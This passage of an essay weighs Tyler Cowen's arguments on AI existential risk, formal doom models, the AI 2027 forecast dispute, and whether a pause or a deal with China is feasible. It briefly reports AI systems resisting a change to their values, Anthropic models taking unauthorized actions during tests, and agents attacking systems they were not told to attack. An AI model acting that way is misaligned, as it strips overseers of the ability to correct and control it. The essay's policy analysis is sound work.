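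Economists have written real models, and referees have accepted some of them. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, imagines a planner weighing faster growth against the chance of extinction, as Markus' Academy (2023) summarized in notes on his lecture. A simplified version shows how such a model works. Suppose AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* each year, carries a yearly extinction risk *d*, and runs for *T* years before people switch it off. Let *v* be the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption. With a standard (logarithmic) measure of well-being, the planner chooses *T* to maximize

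chance of survival × well-being = e^(−dT) × (v + gT)

and should stop when v + gT = g/d. With growth of 10 percent, a risk of 1 percent and *v* equal to 6, the planner runs AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way. If the risk is 2 percent, the planner never starts. The decision depends heavily on *d*, and nothing in the model says what *d* is.

The same is true of Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider "transformative" AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and reach doom by two paths:

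p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ that it starts out aligned but nobody can correct it when circumstances change. Setting all four to 50 percent gives 19 percent. Setting them to 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent gives 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' figure. But Growiec and Prettner picked the inputs to reproduce well-known people's estimates, called them rough guesses and declined to make any prediction. They conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal on safety, and that if nobody can remove the risk, it may be better not to build the technology.

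These papers help someone decide what to do about a given risk. They take the risk as an input, but Cowen asked for a demonstration that it is high.

His claim in the retrospective that the worriers "still refuse" to go through peer review was nevertheless too strong. Jakub Growiec is one of the worriers, and the section of his website headed *Artificial intelligence is a source of existential risk for humanity* lists a 2024 journal article on the subject and a paper with Klaus Prettner that *Economic Modelling* published in 2026. *Philosophical Studies* also accepted *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks in which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich examine how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI.

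Growiec complained that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and that editors prefer to play it safe. Journals rejected his paper with Prettner seven times without sending it to referees. When one finally sent it out, a referee objected that the probabilities were highly subjective and lacked empirical support. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it also shows why Cowen's ideal paper is so hard to publish. He wants referees to approve an estimate of an unprecedented risk, and they tend to reject such estimates because the risk has no precedent. Still, Growiec and Prettner kept submitting the paper, as Cowen had advised in 2023, until a journal accepted it. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose estimates most need defending, took their case to general readers instead.

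### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In June 2025, Cowen thought events had proved him right. *AI 2027* is a detailed story of how AI might outgrow human control within a few years, backed by forecasts of when AI would acquire each ability. Those forecasts rely partly on the "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks an AI can complete. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) found serious problems in the forecasts' calculations.

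The worst problem concerned a "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters gave about 40 percent probability. On such a curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 10 percent less, infinitely many doublings take 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in two and a half years, even if the AI can manage only a nanosecond-long task today. titotal thought the forecasters gave very little reason to believe in such a curve. A simple alternative fitted the past data just as well and led to very different predictions, and the curve shown to the public seemed to differ from the one in the model.

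In his 2025 Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, Cowen quoted the critique at length and called the episode a "vindication" of his demand for peer review and formal modeling. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, found this baffling because he didn't see why flaws in a forecast would prove that it should have been sent to a journal. He also thought the post's title was pejorative. He argued that people have to make decisions anyway, so it helps when forecasters share their estimates and reasons.

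A supporter of peer review could reply that referees would have caught the errors before publication, and an editor could have insisted on corrections. Catching them early matters because many more people read *AI 2027* than will ever read a technical critique of it. A commenter defending *AI 2027* on Mowshowitz's post apparently said that it had gone through a lot of review. If it had, the reviewers either missed the problems or failed to get them fixed, which strengthens the case for an independent editor.

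But a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, found the errors, and Cowen has been dismissive of "weird blog commentators." Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters and also Carlsmith's reviewer, checked the critique for mistakes and updated the model, though titotal said that most of the objections still stood. This all happened within about three months of *AI 2027*'s release, whereas Growiec and Prettner's paper first appeared in March 2025 and didn't reach a journal until 2026. Because the code was open, the blog post *The practical value of flawed models* had already run the simulation with the superexponential curve's probability set to roughly zero.

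So the episode is good evidence for the value of explicit models and hostile readers, and weaker evidence for the value of journal review. It also has little bearing on whether doom is likely, because the disputed calculations concern when AI will reach certain abilities. Correcting them might move the predicted date by years without changing what a very capable system would do.

### Chimpanzees and ground sloths

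Many worriers reply that Cowen is asking for something nobody could provide. One commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge* imagined making the same request ten million years ago, about whether the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight. Nobody could have seen the danger in a trend of sloth deaths. An analyst would have had to speculate that chimpanzees' descendants might invent weapons, with no data to test the idea.

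This is a good answer to Cowen's request on EconTalk for models like those of COVID, but a weaker one to what he asked of Hendrycks, because a model can be useful without predicting anything. It can show which assumptions an argument needs and whether the conclusion still holds when one of them changes.

Another commenter proposed that kind of model for the claim that an AI could improve itself explosively. In the video game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover the ore. A compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, can also be used to improve itself, but the gains soon run out. If each improvement makes possible another one half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first. If each makes possible one at least as large, growth continues until something else runs short. The commenter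 offered $300 for a model that estimated how the gains from AI research would change from one improvement to the next, and suggested checking that it did not imply that an AI should have killed everyone in 1982.

*Where's the foom?*, whose author was looking for such a model when Cowen requested one, says Cowen was right to ask. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A commenter answered that they could do so because they had physics, whereas there is no general science of intelligence from which to calculate AI risk. The author replied that the physicists had not modeled the bomb's effects on society either, and that a model of one central step would be enough to start a discussion. Experiments can also test some steps. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 study in which researchers observed Anthropic's Claude resisting a change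 to its values.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called any mathematical modeling at this stage pure "pretense of knowledge," a phrase from Hayek, whose outlook Cowen recommends for thinking about AI. The objection is awkward for Cowen because his agnosticism applies to refereed models as much as to market prices, so he can use either only to test people who claim to know.

Slow journals are a lesser problem. Researchers can post a paper online while referees review it, and Yudkowsky's arguments have been around for 15 or 20 years by Cowen's count. Cowen also expects AI services to provide useful referee comments soon, which would shorten the wait, though he thinks they will need a proper research paper to review.

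Worriers can also ask Cowen for a model that shows AI is safe, and we can use Growiec and Prettner's formula to see what that model would have to show. Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the main decisions. Growiec and Prettner count it as a takeover even if people hand over control voluntarily, much as Cowen imagined Peru doing. To keep the chance of doom below 1 percent, the chance that such an AI is misaligned, or later becomes so and resists correction, must be below 2 percent. Cowen's best argument for a figure that low is probably the one he made to Hendrycks, that people will keep the AIs that please them, but he didn't give a model for it.

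## Whether a pause is possible

Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from AI, but people still have to decide whether to keep building it. Cowen opposes a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or delay in developing the most advanced models, whether by one company, one country or many. He gave his reasons in the second half of his 2023 essay and intends them to hold even for readers who have no idea how dangerous AI is.

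### The case for going ahead

Cowen answers the objection about boarding an unsafe plane by arguing that Americans can't stay where they are, because AI is ending their technological stability and their country may also lose its dominance. If they do nothing, he wrote, they will still face upheaval and "quite possibly get nothing in return for our trouble."

Cowen also argued that AI makes intelligence more freely available, helps people deal with other existential risks and may extend American hegemony "just a bit more." He asked what kind of civilization lacks the confidence to face more intelligence, and Mowshowitz answered, "The kind of civilization that wants to survive." Cowen argued that waiting invites a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, since governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United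 Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

Cowen's claims that a pause would do harm and that it isn't feasible concern different kinds of pause. China may well get ahead if the United States pauses alone. If both countries pause and can check on each other, neither gets ahead, and the fear of a Chinese version of AI no longer applies. Cowen's only remaining objections are that a joint pause probably can't be arranged and that it would delay AI's benefits.

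A pause would do some harm by delaying AI's benefits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and hopes AI will cure most major diseases within a decade, recalled in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A pause would also delay any help AI could give in reducing other existential risks. If, for illustration, threats such as pandemics and nuclear war together had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would eliminate that risk, a ten-year pause would add about 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction. The pause would then have to lower the risk from AI by more than that to be worthwhile. Cowen gave no figures for either side of this comparison.

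Cowen's reply about the plane works only if nobody can stop AI, which is the claim about feasibility again. AI is one of the two things ending the old stability, so that part of the stability would last longer if governments could hold AI back. The other part may end over Taiwan, but losing influence in Asia is no reason to accept a separate risk of extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that permanent stasis was impossible and had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he said that if everyone must eventually board some plane, he would work on airplane safety.

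### What Cowen expects from China

Cowen did not explain what a more Chinese alignment problem would be. He may have meant that the Chinese government would choose the goals of the most powerful systems, or that Chinese developers would be more likely to lose control of them. The first concern is about who controls AI. In the second case, the developers' nationality would hardly matter once a system had escaped.

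He has since given a reason to worry less about the first possibility. In February 2026, he told Sullivan and Finer, two former Biden administration officials, that the smartest AIs are "very western" because most of the good writing on the internet and in books comes from the West (*AI With a Western Soul*, 2026). He called this arguably the biggest soft power win in history. This addresses only part of the fear, because a government can still give orders to a model with Western habits of thought.

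In that interview he also predicted a stalemate between the United States and China. He said that in the most likely scenarios, Chinese models stay about a year behind American ones while China leads in energy. He thinks a big lead is hard to keep because Chinese companies distill American models, training their own systems on the better models' outputs. If so, an American slowdown would also slow the companies that learn from American models, at least until they caught up.

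Cowen gave a 10 percent chance that China will decide not to pursue AI. He thinks the Communist Party is deeply uncomfortable with the idea that something other than the Party might be the smartest entity in China, and China has turned away from major technologies before. He also expects Washington and Beijing to cooperate eventually against terrorist groups or troublesome smaller powers, much as the United States worked with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. This picture of rivals working together when both feel threatened is more hopeful than his 2023 remarks about the WTO and the UN, though he was not talking about a pause.

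### The arms race and "the bad guy"

A month later The Free Press published his column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*. According to its subtitle, the government may be tempted to put the brakes on AI, but "our enemies won't." That forecast is probably right, though Cowen had just estimated a one-in-ten chance that the main rival would.

He ended the column with a complication, which he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race*. He wrote that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI, by which he meant the United States, "becomes the bad guy itself." He argued that the country is not always a force for good, citing Vietnam as his least controversial example, and that it might behave worse if it could act without constraint. He wanted to combine accelerationism, capitalism and careful military procurement with some of the anti-war suspicion of the New Left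 and the libertarians. He admitted that these ideologies are not entirely consistent and asked readers whether the country could manage this combination.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 hope that AI would extend American hegemony. Hegemony is largely the ability to act without much constraint, so the more AI extends it, the greater the danger he described in March. Cowen can reply that he wanted only a little more hegemony, that Chinese dominance would be worse, and that voters and critics at home can restrain Washington. But the case for racing then depends on those restraints, and he did not say what would keep them strong as the government acquires more capable weapons and surveillance. A joint slowdown would reduce both this danger and the danger of losing control of AI.

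Cowen opened an August 2026 column in The Free Press by saying that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. The column was mainly about a possible financial crash. Situational Awareness, an AI-oriented hedge fund, had lost $35 billion within two weeks in July, but he did not find this very worrying. Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, and he expects the foundations of AI to outlast any bankruptcies in the same way.

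However, a crash is a poor guide to a deliberate pause. When an AI company fails, somebody else can buy its chips and carry on, but a law could forbid using them for training. Cowen allowed that political circumstances would affect the exact speed of progress, though he thought the logic of the technology would matter more. Dave Karpf (2026) took the opposite view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies follow money and regulation changes what is profitable.

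### How much room America has

Mowshowitz saw the China argument in Cowen's essay as the race mentality that people worried about AI had been warning about for decades. Even if the argument were correct, he said, it would not change how likely disaster is once the race is under way. Using numbers he did not endorse, he supposed that everyone dies with 50 percent probability if America builds AGI quickly and 75 percent if China builds it. In that case, he said, perhaps America should go first, but with a heavy heart and without pretending that the 50 percent is close to zero.

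His numbers also show how unlikely cooperation must be before seeking it becomes a mistake. Suppose a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 10 percent, and failed talks would shrink America's lead enough to raise the risk from 50 to 55 percent. Trying for an agreement is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 11 percent. If failure instead let China win the race, raising the risk to 75 percent, the chance would have to be above 38 percent. Cowen therefore needs to show both that a deal is unlikely and that a failed attempt would increase the risk.

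How much a pause would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead over China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power, equivalent to one or two years of progress. The safety laws under discussion mostly require companies to publish their policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He thought these laws would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, so an American model that would have been ten times as big as China's best would be about 9.8 times as big. Selling China advanced chips would do far more damage, cutting the American advantage in newly added computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about twice.

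These figures count against the claim that reporting rules will lose the race, but a one-sided pause of a year or two would use up the whole lead. Alexander replies that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, under a treaty that China also signs. He also notes that safety advocates favor devices that reveal where chips are, which would help stop smuggling now and police a treaty later.

The American lead may also have narrowed since he wrote. By December 2026 the strongest models that anyone could download were Chinese, some months behind the best American systems. A lead of months leaves time for careful testing and perhaps a brief delay, but not for the pause of years that some researchers want.

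Alexander has questioned whether winning the AI race matters at all. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he observed that Edison may have won the electricity race, but his descendants do not rule the world and every developed country has electricity. The printing press, Cowen's favorite comparison, did not give Mainz, where Gutenberg developed it, power over the rest of Europe either. If AI is like printing, a Chinese lead of a year or two should not be very frightening. The race does matter if AI gives whoever is ahead lasting power over everyone else, but then the history of printing is little evidence of whether AI is safe.

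Another reply does not require China's consent. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner rejected both shutting AI down and going for it. He compared these positions to the two loud camps of the pandemic, one for permanent lockdown and the other for letting the virus spread. He preferred a crash program for alignment, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, which hurried COVID vaccines into use. Cowen also supports alignment research, so the two differ mainly over its urgency. But the program helps only if researchers finish before companies build the dangerous systems, and more time would make that more likely.

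### The slowdowns of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested Cowen's claim. In June the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) counted twenty days off the market and noted that the government restricted OpenAI's models next. The government can therefore pull a leading product quickly, without a treaty or a new law. But the order covered finished models at one company, and stopping work on their successors in every country would be a far larger task.

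Companies also slowed some of their own work. Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams after its models took unauthorized actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

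In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Cowen was still pressing his challenge about markets that week, according to Yglesias. More than a thousand AI industry workers signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier." Faster, Please! reported on the letter but doubted that any slowdown would follow, partly because of China. Amodei then proposed his plan for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within a day.

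Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, which partly supports Cowen's opposition to one at the time. The models of that year were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that by 2026 AI was helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He now believes that one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

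Amodei still shares Cowen's main objections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Yet he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

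The delay proves that a leading company can voluntarily hold back during a race, but it gains very little time. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's model it delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic is also trying a two-week wait before using each new model for AI research, which would have a larger effect if the company continued it, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks in the same model. By this measure, Cowen's "not much" has been right so far, at least for voluntary steps by one company.

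### Getting China to agree

Cowen's doubts about cooperation have some recent support. In June, Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that he saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. When Amodei included coordination with China in his September plan, Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script. But Stan pointed out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that the plan also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Beijing was rejecting restraint on terms that would keep it behind, and it might respond differently to an equal bargain.

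Cowen's examples of failed cooperation are also a poor match for a pause. The WTO and the UN need agreement among many countries, while a pause mainly needs agreement between the two that lead in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1972 to limit some of their missiles, even as they threatened to destroy each other. But they could detect those tests and count missile silos from a distance, and a training run inside a data center is much harder to detect.

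Some cooperation on AI has begun. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact," which the Prime Minister's Office said would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. The hotline shows that some cooperation is possible, but neither it nor the proposed Compact would halt AI development.

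In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Noah Smith (2026) argues that the missing step is to make China "properly scared." A country that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on trusting America. Cowen's description of a Communist Party threatened by AI makes this more plausible. But Alexander thinks Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence and are concentrating on factories, robots and drones. Someone would have to convince them that far more capable systems are coming before warning them about the danger.

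People who want a slowdown disagree about who should move first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei, by contrast, would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.
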